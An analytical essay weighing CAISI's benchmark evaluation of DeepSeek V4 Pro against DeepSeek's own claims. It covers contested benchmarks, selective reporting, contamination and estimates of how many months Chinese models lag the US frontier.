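### How much of the disagreement this explains

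The difference on SWE-bench Verified explains only a small part of the overall disagreement. Across CAISI's nine benchmarks, V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by an average of 4.8 points. If CAISI had found the same 0.2-point gap on this benchmark as DeepSeek did, the average gap would still have been 4.2 points.

The effect on CAISI's overall score is also small, because SWE-bench Verified carries only a tenth of the weight. By a rough calculation, raising V4 Pro's result to the 80.6 that DeepSeek reported would narrow its 199-point gap to Opus 4.6 by only 10 to 15 points. At the rate at which leading US models improve in CAISI's data, that would shorten the eight-month lag by about a week.

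The harness and the token budget could matter more if they also lowered V4 Pro's scores on CAISI's two other agentic benchmarks, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. CAISI used the same agent for both, with twice the token budget. If the set-up lowered V4 Pro's score by five points relative to Opus 4.6's on all three tests, correcting for that would reduce the average gap from 4.8 points to 3.1. The effect could be larger on longer tasks, but no one has published a run of V4 Pro on either benchmark in a different harness.

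Even then, V4 Pro would trail by about 11 points on PortBench and 9 on CTF-Archive-Diamond. Its largest deficit was 17 points on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which didn't involve CAISI's agent. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from tests that DeepSeek didn't report.

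## Tests that only one side ran

V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 scored about the same on six of CAISI's nine benchmarks. All of Opus 4.6's advantage came from the other three: ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. DeepSeek published no V4 Pro score for any of them.

### Where the gap is

| Benchmarks | V4 Pro, average | Opus 4.6, average | Share of CAISI's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPQA Diamond, FrontierScience and the three mathematics sets | 87.8 | 87.2 | 50% |
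| ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond | 40.7 | 56.3 | 50% |

The three tests carry half the weight because CAISI weighted its five domains equally. CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only cybersecurity test and ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning test, so each counts for 20%. PortBench and SWE-bench Verified are both software engineering tests, so PortBench counts for 10%. Each mathematics test counts for less than 7%.

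With these weights, V4 Pro averages 63.1 and Opus 4.6 averages 70.7, a gap of 7.7 points before rounding. An unweighted average of the nine benchmarks gives a gap of 4.8 points. The three tests add 7.8 points to the weighted gap, and the other six together reduce it by 0.1.

This calculation is only an illustration, because CAISI used a statistical model and 16 benchmarks for its overall score, not an average of nine percentages. In that model, a test's influence also depends on how hard its tasks are and which other AI models attempted them.

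The two models nearly tie on the other six partly because of easy tests. In mathematics, for example, V4 Pro leads by about three problems out of 143. Both models solved almost all of them, which leaves little room to show which is better.

CAISI's December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking includes GPT-5's scores on four of the six benchmarks in the first group, and V4 Pro beat all four scores. So CAISI's finding that V4 Pro matches GPT-5 must also depend on tests where V4 Pro did relatively badly.

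| Benchmark | V4 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.6 | 63.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90.4 | 86.9 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97.1 | 91.9 |
| SMT 2025 | 95.7 | 91.8 |

CAISI may have changed its set-up between the two reports, but that is unlikely to explain a lead on all four. It hasn't published GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, PortBench or CTF-Archive-Diamond, so outsiders can't tell which of these benchmarks brought V4 Pro back down to GPT-5's level. Older cybersecurity benchmarks may also have raised GPT-5's rating.

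### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In an invented example, the first grid contains several grey shapes, and the second shows the same shapes coloured according to how many holes each has. The model then gets a new grid of grey shapes and has to return the coloured version.

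The puzzles require little knowledge beyond basic concepts that children usually acquire before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report. People can solve them without training.

CAISI used the semi-private set, which has 120 puzzles. ARC Prize doesn't publish them, but it has to send them to AI companies' servers whenever it tests a closed model. It requires those companies not to keep the data, and acknowledges that some puzzles may still leak over time. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers, so its test didn't show DeepSeek the puzzles. It tested the US models through cloud services. If any puzzles leaked that way, US companies would be more likely to benefit than DeepSeek, though there is no evidence that this happened.

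If CAISI used all 120 puzzles, the margin of error on Opus 4.6's 17-point lead is about 12 points, so the lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The foundation doesn't list a score for the April version of V4 Pro. ARC Prize's *Results*, whose entries begin in June 2026, gives 61.3% for the finished version that DeepSeek released in August. CAISI's scores aren't directly comparable with the foundation's, because the two add up results differently. AI Stats, a site that collects scores, lists 69.2% for Opus 4.6 on the foundation's private puzzles, about six points higher than CAISI's figure.

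Even so, these scores support CAISI's finding. The finished V4 Pro came out almost four months after the preview and, by DeepSeek's own figures, was much stronger than the preview on other tests. It still scored about eight points below Opus 4.6 on the foundation's scale, so the preview was very probably behind too. The foundation generally tests an open model through its developer's own service when there is one, so CAISI's servers are less likely to have caused the low score.

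The foundation's scores also give a rough measure of DeepSeek's lag behind Opus 4.6 on this one test. V4.1 Flash was the first DeepSeek model on its list to beat Opus 4.6's 69.2%, with 72.9% on 10 September 2026, seven months after Opus 4.6 came out.

### PortBench

In a PortBench task, a model might have to take a Python program that reads a spreadsheet and prints the total of each column, and rewrite it in Rust. Hidden tests then run the new version on inputs that might include an empty file or a column with missing numbers. CAISI reports the "maximum percentage" of hidden tests that the rewritten program passes. That wording suggests CAISI counts the best version a model produces, but CAISI doesn't explain the term.

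A repair on SWE-bench Verified may change only a few lines, but a port requires the model to understand and reproduce the whole program.

The number of tasks is secret, but V4 Pro's score of 43.8% and standard error of 5.4 points imply at most about 84 independent tasks by the usual formula. If tasks could earn partial credit, the number would probably be smaller.

V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 points. CAISI hasn't published a standard error for Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.8 had nearly the same score and a standard error of 4.0 points. If Opus 4.6's standard error was similar, the margin of error on the gap is about 13 points. As with ARC-AGI-2, chance is unlikely to explain Opus 4.6's lead, but the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 16 points.

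### CTF-Archive-Diamond

In a simple capture-the-flag challenge, a small program might ask for a user's name without checking its length, so a very long name could overwrite part of the program's memory. The model has to find this flaw, write an input that takes control of the program, and then read the file that contains the hidden text, called the flag.

Some accounts of the evaluation treated this as CAISI's second private test, but CAISI called it public in its July report.

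The underlying challenges are public. *CTF Archive* (Gupta, Gabani and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of more than 650 challenges from contests held over more than a decade, covering breaking into programs, cryptography, reverse engineering, websites and digital forensics. Arizona State University's teaching site pwn.college lets anyone attempt the challenges and publishes the files on GitHub.

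Solutions to many of them are probably public too. Contestants often publish explanations of how they solved a challenge. Gupta and colleagues mention a site that collects these explanations, but note that they are often scant. Researchers have also turned hundreds of challenges from the archive into an environment for training AI agents. Any developer could therefore have trained a model on this material, deliberately or not.

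The test's challenges are public, so it can't show how much of GPT-5.5's 39-point lead over V4 Pro comes from skill and how much from exposure to more old challenges. V4 Pro's 32% score is also an estimate, so its 14-point gap to Opus 4.6 is the least certain of the three gaps.

### Selective reporting

The disagreement may have arisen because DeepSeek chose to report the tests on which V4 Pro did well. The absence of these three tests from its results is only weak evidence of that, because DeepSeek couldn't have run PortBench, which CAISI keeps secret, or run the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on its own.

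But DeepSeek could have used public alternatives. ARC-AGI-2 also has 120 public evaluation puzzles, and CAISI had already tested Chinese models in 2025 on two public cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench. DeepSeek reported neither kind of test, so its table couldn't show a weakness in either area.

According to CAISI, Z.ai also reported no cybersecurity results for GLM-5.2. Results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 show how much the choice of tests can matter. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 a week after its release on 41 vulnerabilities in the browser engine V8. It never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious kind of break-in. The strongest US models did so on an average of 20 of the 41.

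However, selective reporting can't be the whole explanation for V4 Pro. DeepSeek also didn't report results for four of the six benchmarks on which the models were level: FrontierScience and CAISI's three mathematics sets. V4 Pro averaged 90.8 on those four and Opus 4.6 averaged 88.3. If DeepSeek had published only V4 Pro's best results, the model should have done worse on most of the tests that DeepSeek left out, but instead it did worse in particular areas.

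The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference between the two tables, but not why V4 Pro scored badly on the three tests.

### Contamination and training for the test

A second explanation is that V4 Pro's public scores overstate its ability. Its training data might have included the answers, or DeepSeek might have trained it on tasks that closely resemble well-known benchmarks, which would raise its scores on those benchmarks more than its general ability.

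Critics call the second practice "benchmaxxing". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected it in Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose performance he found brittle. His suspicion was not about V4 Pro, and he co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot.

New problems are a good test for memorised answers. DeepSeek reported 95.2% for V4 Pro on a mathematics tournament held in February 2026, no more than twelve weeks before the model's release, which left little time for the problems to enter its training data. *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AIME 2026*, by the evaluation company LayerLens, reports a similar score of 96.7% on a different contest. That is almost the same as the 97.1% that CAISI measured on a 2025 practice version of that contest. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports that V4 Pro also came second of 28 models on a set of research mathematics questions dated January 2026.

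These results make it unlikely that V4 Pro had simply memorized its mathematics answers. They don't rule out heavy training on contest problems, because new contests contain familiar kinds of question. But a model that can solve new contest problems after such training has a real skill, even if a narrow one.

Contamination also doesn't easily explain the cybersecurity result. V4 Pro solved about a third of the challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose answers are public. If its scores depended on whether answers were public, it should have done well there.

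ARC-AGI-2 allows a more direct comparison, because its public and semi-private puzzles are about equally hard. ARC Prize expects a model's scores on the two sets to be within three points of each other. A much higher public score would suggest that the model had trained on the public puzzles. ARC Prize hasn't published this comparison for V4 Pro, but it has for a later, smaller DeepSeek model. *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that the model solved 72 of the 120 public puzzles (60%) and scored 61.4% on the semi-private ones, which gives no sign that it had memorised the public set.

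### Public and held-out software tests

The evidence is more mixed in software engineering. CAISI has published scores for seven models on both the public SWE-bench Verified and the non-public PortBench. The table combines its May and July results, rounded to whole numbers, and includes Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held-out) | Difference |
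|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81 | 78 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Opus 4.6 | 79 | 60 | 19 |
| Opus 4.8 | 87 | 61 | 26 |
| V4 Pro | 74 | 44 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75 | 42 | 33 |

V4 Pro scores 30 points lower on PortBench than on the public test, while GPT-5.5 scores three points lower. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, has almost the same pair of scores as V4 Pro, so the 30-point drop is no better evidence that DeepSeek trained for the public test than that OpenAI did.

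The benchmarks also measure different things, so a model can improve on one without improving much on the other. Opus 4.8 scored eight points higher than Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-bench Verified test but only about one point higher on PortBench. PortBench is probably harder for most models, and some models with similar scores on SWE-bench Verified have different scores on PortBench.

There is still some reason for suspicion. CAISI's SWE-bench Verified score for V4 Pro was lower than other testers'. If DeepSeek's 80.6% were used instead, the gap between V4 Pro's SWE-bench Verified and PortBench scores would be 37 points, the largest of the seven.

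In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro also trailed Opus 4.6 by more on private tasks than on public ones. It trailed by between 0.2 and 1.9 points on three public sets of software repairs, and by 13 points on 30 private tasks that DeepSeek collected from its engineers. The 13-point gap is close to the 16-point gap on PortBench, although DeepSeek and CAISI wrote their tasks separately and had opposite interests in the result. DeepSeek's gap could be due to chance, but it makes PortBench harder to dismiss as a test designed to make Chinese models look bad.

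The private tasks may have exposed training aimed at public repair tests, or they may have been harder, and the published scores can't show which. A better test would compare scores on new and old tasks of the same kind and difficulty, as ARC Prize does with its puzzles.

### A real weakness

The remaining explanation is that V4 Pro was worse than Opus 4.6 at some kinds of work. The evidence is strongest in cybersecurity, where Chinese models had trailed on public tests before V4 Pro. In its December 2025 report, CAISI compared GPT-5 with Kimi K2 Thinking.

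| Public benchmark | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 73.5 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 65.6 | 50.5 | 15.1 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 84.3 | 7.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 86.9 | 83.8 | 3.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 89.3 | 0.5 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 93.1 | −1.3 |

All six tests are public, so secrecy can't explain why the gap is much wider in cybersecurity. DeepSeek published similar evidence in its August model card, where the April preview of V4 Pro scored 25.6 points below Opus 4.8 on the cybersecurity test.

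DeepSeek's training method may be part of the reason. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training a separate specialist model for each target area, more than ten in all, and then training V4 to imitate all of them. Its examples of these areas are mathematics, coding, agentic work and following instructions. The list isn't complete, but it doesn't include cybersecurity or visual puzzles. A developer that concentrates on some skills will usually produce a model that is uneven in others, without intending to mislead.

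V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.4 by 2.5 points on the February tournament and by 15.8 points on the much harder Apex problems, where it scored 38.3% to GPT-5.4's 54.1%. On both tests, GPT-5.4's odds of solving a problem are about twice V4 Pro's. The models may therefore be equally far apart on both, and the tournament gap may look small only because both models scored so high.

V4 Pro scored below GPT-5.4 on Apex, a public test that DeepSeek itself chose to report, so neither secrecy nor test selection can explain that gap. But V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on Apex, 38.3% to 34.5%, so difficulty alone can't explain why it trailed Opus 4.6 on other tests. V4 Pro also beat GPT-5.4 on the related Apex Shortlist, which suggests that the two models' relative strength depends on the problems.

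Task length may also be a factor, since PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond both require many steps and an early mistake can spoil the rest. Other Chinese models have struggled with long cybersecurity tasks. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the most capable US models reached 28.5.

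However, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on Toolathlon, which involves long sequences of actions with many different tools. *DeepSeek-V4* cites the model's results on Toolathlon and MCPAtlas as evidence that it performs well outside DeepSeek's own software. In Vals AI's tests, V4 Pro also did about as well as Opus 4.6 on software repairs that would take a person one to four hours.

Length also can't explain the ARC-AGI-2 result, because the model gives a single answer to each short puzzle. Unfamiliarity is a better explanation for that result, but it doesn't explain the cybersecurity result well, because old capture-the-flag challenges are a familiar type of problem with many published examples. V4 Pro therefore probably had several separate weaknesses.

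A real weakness best explains the cybersecurity gap and probably the ARC-AGI-2 gap too. For PortBench, it is hard to tell whether the gap comes from a real weakness in long software work or from training that favoured public tests. The two explanations could also share a cause, since a model trained mainly on short repairs may be good at those and worse at rewriting whole programs.

### Secret tests and national interest

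One reasonable objection to relying on these three tests is that outsiders can't check PortBench or the semi-private puzzles for mistakes. OpenAI found serious faults in SWE-bench Verified only because it could examine the tasks, and PortBench may have faults too.

CAISI also has an interest in how the comparison turns out, because it is part of a government competing with China in AI. It might prefer tests that make Chinese models look weak, even if it doesn't falsify any results.

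CAISI partly answers this by saying it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have dropped the ones on which V4 Pro did well. Its GPQA Diamond score for V4 Pro was also almost the same as DeepSeek's. It published results that favoured V4 Pro, including higher scores than Opus 4.6 in mathematics, which a tester determined to discredit the model would have had little reason to do.

Secrecy also matters less than it first appears. PortBench is the only one of the three tests that CAISI both wrote and kept private. Removing it and giving SWE-bench Verified the full weight for software engineering reduces the weighted gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 only from 7.7 points to 6.6. ARC-AGI-2 belongs to an independent nonprofit, whose own results for later DeepSeek models are consistent with CAISI's. The nonprofit accepts donations from AI companies but says that donors have no influence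 over its tests. The cybersecurity challenges and V4 Pro's weights are both public, so an outside group with enough computing power could check that result directly.

The British government took part in the Kimi K3 assessment, which gives some further reassurance about CAISI's methods. That reassurance is limited because Britain is a close US ally and the assessment didn't cover V4 Pro.

The advance commitment doesn't rule out that CAISI chose benchmarks based on earlier Chinese models' weaknesses. By December 2025, CAISI knew that the best Chinese model it had tested was far behind GPT-5 in cybersecurity but close to it in science. CAISI also doesn't appear to have published a dated list of its nine benchmarks before the evaluation.

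The domain weights are also a judgement. CAISI reasonably gives cybersecurity a fifth of the total because it bears directly on CAISI's national security work, but a company choosing a model to write reports might give it no weight. The table shows how the gap changes with cybersecurity's weight if the other domains are still weighted equally.

| Domains included | Opus 4.6's lead over V4 Pro |
|---|---|
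| All five | 7.7 points |
| Without cybersecurity | 6.1 points |
| Without abstract reasoning | 5.3 points |
| Without either | 2.4 points |

Opus 4.6 stays ahead in every case, but more than two-thirds of its lead comes from two domains that have one test each. CAISI could make the result easier to trust by testing each of those domains with several benchmarks and letting an independent group inspect PortBench without making its tasks public.

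## What other evaluators measured

Evaluators independent of DeepSeek and the US government mostly placed the April preview of V4 Pro below Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Their results imply lags of two to eight months. Much of that spread comes from which older model V4 Pro is compared with, not from the scores themselves.

### Artificial Analysis

In its launch-day post *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026), the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave V4 Pro 52 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines the results of ten tests. At maximum effort, V4 Pro scored ten points more than DeepSeek's V3.2 and two fewer than Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

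The post describes DeepSeek's model as behind the frontier and level with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, although it could mean either V4 Pro or the smaller V4 Flash. Its text gives no index scores for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5. Sonnet 4.6 came out on 17 February 2026, nine weeks before V4 Pro, so treating the two as equal gives a lag of about two months. That understates the lag, because Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-sized model. On Epoch AI's capability scale, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already passed Sonnet 4.6's level in November 2025, which would make the lag about five months.

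One of the ten tests, the office-work benchmark GDPval-AA, also appears in DeepSeek's launch table. It runs every model in the same open-source harness, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*. DeepSeek listed 1554 for V4 Pro, the same rating Artificial Analysis published the same day, so DeepSeek almost certainly took the number from there. V4 Pro trailed both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in that row, which is therefore independent evidence.

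The other tests include customer-service conversations, scientific programming and questions about long documents. None is dedicated to cybersecurity or visual puzzles, so the index can't confirm or contradict CAISI's results in the two domains that contribute most to Opus 4.6's lead.

Artificial Analysis was most critical of how V4 Pro handles questions it can't answer. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that lets models decline a question, V4 Pro had a hallucination rate of 94%. This means that when V4 Pro couldn't answer a question correctly, it nearly always gave a wrong answer instead of declining, not that 94% of all its answers were wrong.

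The test's overall score runs from −100 to 100. It adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores refusals. V4 Pro scored −10. Together with the 94% rate, that implies it got about 43% of the questions right and 53% wrong, and declined about 3%. V3.2 scored −21, and V4 Pro improved on that mainly by getting more questions right.

This finding qualifies one of V4 Pro's best results in DeepSeek's table, its lead of more than 11 points over Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA-Verified. DeepSeek reported the share of correct answers, a measure that doesn't penalise guessing. Lucky guesses probably explain little of such a large lead, but users would find it hard to tell V4 Pro's correct answers from its confident mistakes.

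V4 Pro also wrote 190 million tokens on the index's tests, making it one of the wordiest models Artificial Analysis had tested. Running the whole index still cost only $1,071, compared with $4,811 for Opus 4.7. But a model that writes this much is more likely to score lower under a tight token budget, such as the one CAISI set for its agentic tests.

### Epoch AI's capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the closest outside equivalent to CAISI's overall score. Epoch AI fits results from many benchmarks to a single scale and estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of the models tested on it. It sets GPT-5's score at 150 and scores only models with results on at least four benchmarks.

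The data behind its comparison of open and closed models, which runs to 28 May 2026, lists V4 Pro without a score, probably because the model had too few results. The best stand-in is Kimi K2.6, which came out four days before V4 Pro and scored slightly higher on Artificial Analysis' index.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
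| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 156.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.2 |
| V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | None |

Kimi's score falls between those of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, slightly closer to GPT-5's. The lag is eight months if Kimi is matched to GPT-5, and five if it is matched to Gemini 3 Pro, the first frontier model that did at least as well. If V4 Pro was a little weaker than Kimi, as Artificial Analysis found, its score would be even closer to GPT-5's. These comparisons are imprecise because Kimi's uncertainty range, 148.4 to 159.3, includes every other score in the table.

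Epoch AI also estimated the lag for open-weight models in general. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six months when Epoch AI required the open model to score strictly higher than the older model.

Both figures may be too low. Epoch AI noted that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. Developers also supplied some of the scores in Epoch's index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

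Private tests might exaggerate the gap, according to the same analysis. To keep their tasks secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. CAISI ran V4 Pro itself instead of using an outside host.

### Time horizons, user votes and a combined ranking

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR has also measured Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but its log of results through May 2026 doesn't include V4 Pro. The most recent Chinese model in the log is Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. METR can't test every model, and before testing an open one it has to find a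 reliable host that won't keep METR's private tasks.

User votes are more plentiful but harder to interpret. On the website Arena, people choose the better of two models' answers to the same prompt, and the site turns the votes into Elo-style ratings. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), a bank's copy of the list, shows two versions of Opus 4.6 in the top two places on 8 April, just before V4 Pro came out, and GPT-5.4 at its high setting in sixth.

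Arena (2026) rated V4 Pro at 1,500 and GPT-5.4 at 1,527 on coding prompts on 14 May, so GPT-5.4 would win about 54% of votes between them. On the general chat leaderboard for 18 November, Arena listed "DeepSeek-V4-Pro" at 1,458 and Opus 4.6 at 1,503, so Opus would win about 56%. The November list doesn't show whether the DeepSeek entry is the April or the August version.

These ratings can't sensibly be converted into months. In November, a version of ChatGPT-4o from March 2025 ranked 95th on the same leaderboard, ahead of GPT-5.2 (104th) and GPT-5 (108th), both at high effort. The two newer models are far better at difficult technical work, but voters mostly ask everyday questions and may prefer the friendlier or clearer of two correct answers.

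Doroshenko combined results from many leaderboards and ranked V4 Pro 19th of 1,059 models, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. That would put it about two to four months behind. But the ranking came soon after the launch and was based on only two tests, both in mathematics, V4 Pro's strongest area.

In outside testing, V4 Pro scored 86.5% on Apex Shortlist, compared with the 90.2% that DeepSeek reported using its special mathematics prompt. DeepSeek listed 85.9% for Opus 4.6, so the lower score would cut V4 Pro's lead over it from 4.3 percentage points to 0.6.

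### The lag figures side by side

| Source of the estimate | Models it was matched with | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's scores, as CAISI read them | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Doroshenko | Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 to 4 months |
| Artificial Analysis | Sonnet 4.6, or the first frontier model at its level | About 2 or 5 months |
| DeepSeek's own estimate, for reasoning only | Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and between Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | 3 to 6 months |
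| Epoch AI, average for the best open-weight models | Different models on different days | 4 or 6 months |
| Epoch AI's scores, with Kimi K2.6 as a stand-in | Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5 | 5 or 8 months |
| CAISI | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

Choosing a different reference model can change the estimated lag by three months, even if every score stays the same, because the frontier advances in jumps. On Epoch AI's scale, it barely moved between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, then rose by more than three points at once. A model that scores between those two levels can be dated to either August or November. CAISI's statement that V4 Pro "performs similarly to GPT-5" places it in August. If V4 Pro was slightly better than GPT-5, dating it by the first model to at least match its score would give a shorter lag.

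DeepSeek estimated that V4 Pro was three to six months behind, which slightly overstates the gap. Based on the release dates of the models DeepSeek used as references, V4 Pro was roughly two to five months behind.

A lag measured at launch grows until a better model replaces the old one. CAISI put V4 Pro at GPT-5's level, about eight months behind in April. By the same measure, it was a full year behind by August. Epoch AI's averages include this growth and are still lower than CAISI's figure. All these estimates use US models' public release dates. If US companies had stronger unreleased models, V4 Pro was further behind the best models in existence.

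A model's score on an index depends heavily on which tests the index includes. The April version of V4 Pro first scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index. After Artificial Analysis switched to a new set of nine tests, the same model scored 44, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. Scores from different versions of an index therefore can't be compared, and a model's rank can also change when an evaluator replaces older tests with harder ones.

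### Whether the gap was widening

CAISI's trend chart prompted a second dispute, over whether Chinese models were falling further behind over time. In the open-models newsletter *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) read the chart as showing a widening gap, as The Decoder had. The Decoder contrasted the chart with Artificial Analysis' index, on which the gap between the US and China had stayed roughly constant.

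CAISI's chart plots estimated ability on a scale of odds, based on tests that include cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. Artificial Analysis's chart plots a combined test score that includes neither as a separate domain. If US models were improving fastest at cybersecurity, for example, the gap could widen on CAISI's chart and stay the same on Artificial Analysis's.

A gap in points can also widen while the lag in months stays constant. If Chinese models are always eight months behind and the frontier gains 30 points a month, they trail by 240 points. If the frontier speeds up to 55 points a month, roughly its recent pace on CAISI's scale, they trail by 440. CAISI itself never wrote that the gap was widening.

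The gap in points also depends on the date of the comparison. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 one day before V4 Pro came out, which widened that gap but didn't change the date when US models first reached V4 Pro's level.

Epoch AI's figures show at most a small increase in the lag. Open-weight models trailed by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and by four months in early 2026. For Chinese models, open or closed, Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4 Pro would be close to that average, while a lag of two months would be half the minimum.

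Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported a much smaller-sounding gap of 2.7% between the top US and Chinese models on a user-vote leaderboard. With ratings near 1,500, that is about 40 points, at which the US model would be expected to win roughly 56% of votes between the two. The percentage means little because the zero point of such ratings is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing the predicted votes.

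Later evidence suggests that the gap in cybersecurity is narrowing. In UK AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. That put it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Together, these measurements don't establish a general trend in either direction.

### Later Chinese models

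Developers' claims also differed from outside test results for later Chinese models. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. Opus 4.7 was exactly two months old at the time, so the claim implied a lag of at most two months. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with the six-month-old GPT-5.2 overall and found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The two sides were closer on GLM-5.2 than on V4 Pro. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, and rated its cybersecurity skills as level with those of Opus 4.6, which was then four months old.

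Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. It had a large lead over Opus 4.8 on the benchmarks Moonshot chose but did poorly in government cybersecurity tests. UK AISI and CAISI found that it completed the whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The assessment covered only cybersecurity, so it provides no estimate of Kimi K3's overall lag to compare with Moonshot's claims.

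### The official V4 Pro of August 2026

DeepSeek replaced the April preview with an official version, V4-Pro-0813, in August. In *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, Willison (2026) found it available through a paid service on 12 August, before he could find an announcement page. As far as he could tell, the benchmark scores first appeared in DeepSeek's WeChat group and were then copied to Reddit and Hacker News. DeepSeek then released the weights.

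China Daily's *China's DeepSeek upgrades its V4 Pro model* (2026) reported that V4 Pro was closing in on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and surpassing it in some tests. Fable 5 had come out on 9 June, so readers could again infer a lag of about two months. DeepSeek's model card called the new version "broadly competitive with the strongest proprietary models available". These are the results for the public tests on which DeepSeek listed all three models:

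| Benchmark | V4-Pro-0813 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 42.7 | 49.8 | 53.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 60.0 | 57.9 | 63.0 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 87.9 | 85.0 | 88.0 |
| Cybergym | 83.3 | 78.3 | 83.1 |
| DeepSWE | 62.7 | 58.0 | 70.0 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 74.1 | 76.2 | 77.9 |
| AutomationBench | 31.8 | 27.2 | 29.1 |

Counting four more results on the card, V4-Pro-0813 beat Opus 4.8 on five tests, lost on five and tied on one. It beat Fable 5 on two of nine tests, leading by 0.2 points on Cybergym. China Daily named both of those wins and the near tie on Terminal Bench, but none of the larger deficits. DeepSeek again included unfavourable results, such as two internal coding tests on which both Anthropic models scored higher.

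The official version did much better than the preview in outside tests. It scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' revised index, compared with 44 for the preview. Surge AI, which tests models on professional work, also noted how much of the gap DeepSeek had closed since the previews. On Surge's test of complicated instructions, V4 Pro reached 83% of the top score for less than a tenth of the cost.

Other outside results were less favourable than DeepSeek's comparison with Fable 5. Vals AI ranked the official version 27th of 36 models on its main index, with 53.0%, although some of the models above it may be newer. It still scored below Opus 4.6, a model six months older, on ARC Prize's visual puzzles. These results don't give a single estimate of how far the model lags. CAISI doesn't appear to have published a test of this version.

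### Concordia AI's evaluation

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, to evaluate the official version. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) appeared in late November. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests itself, for a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the results. DeepSeek had no right to review, change or block the findings, as *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) also reported.

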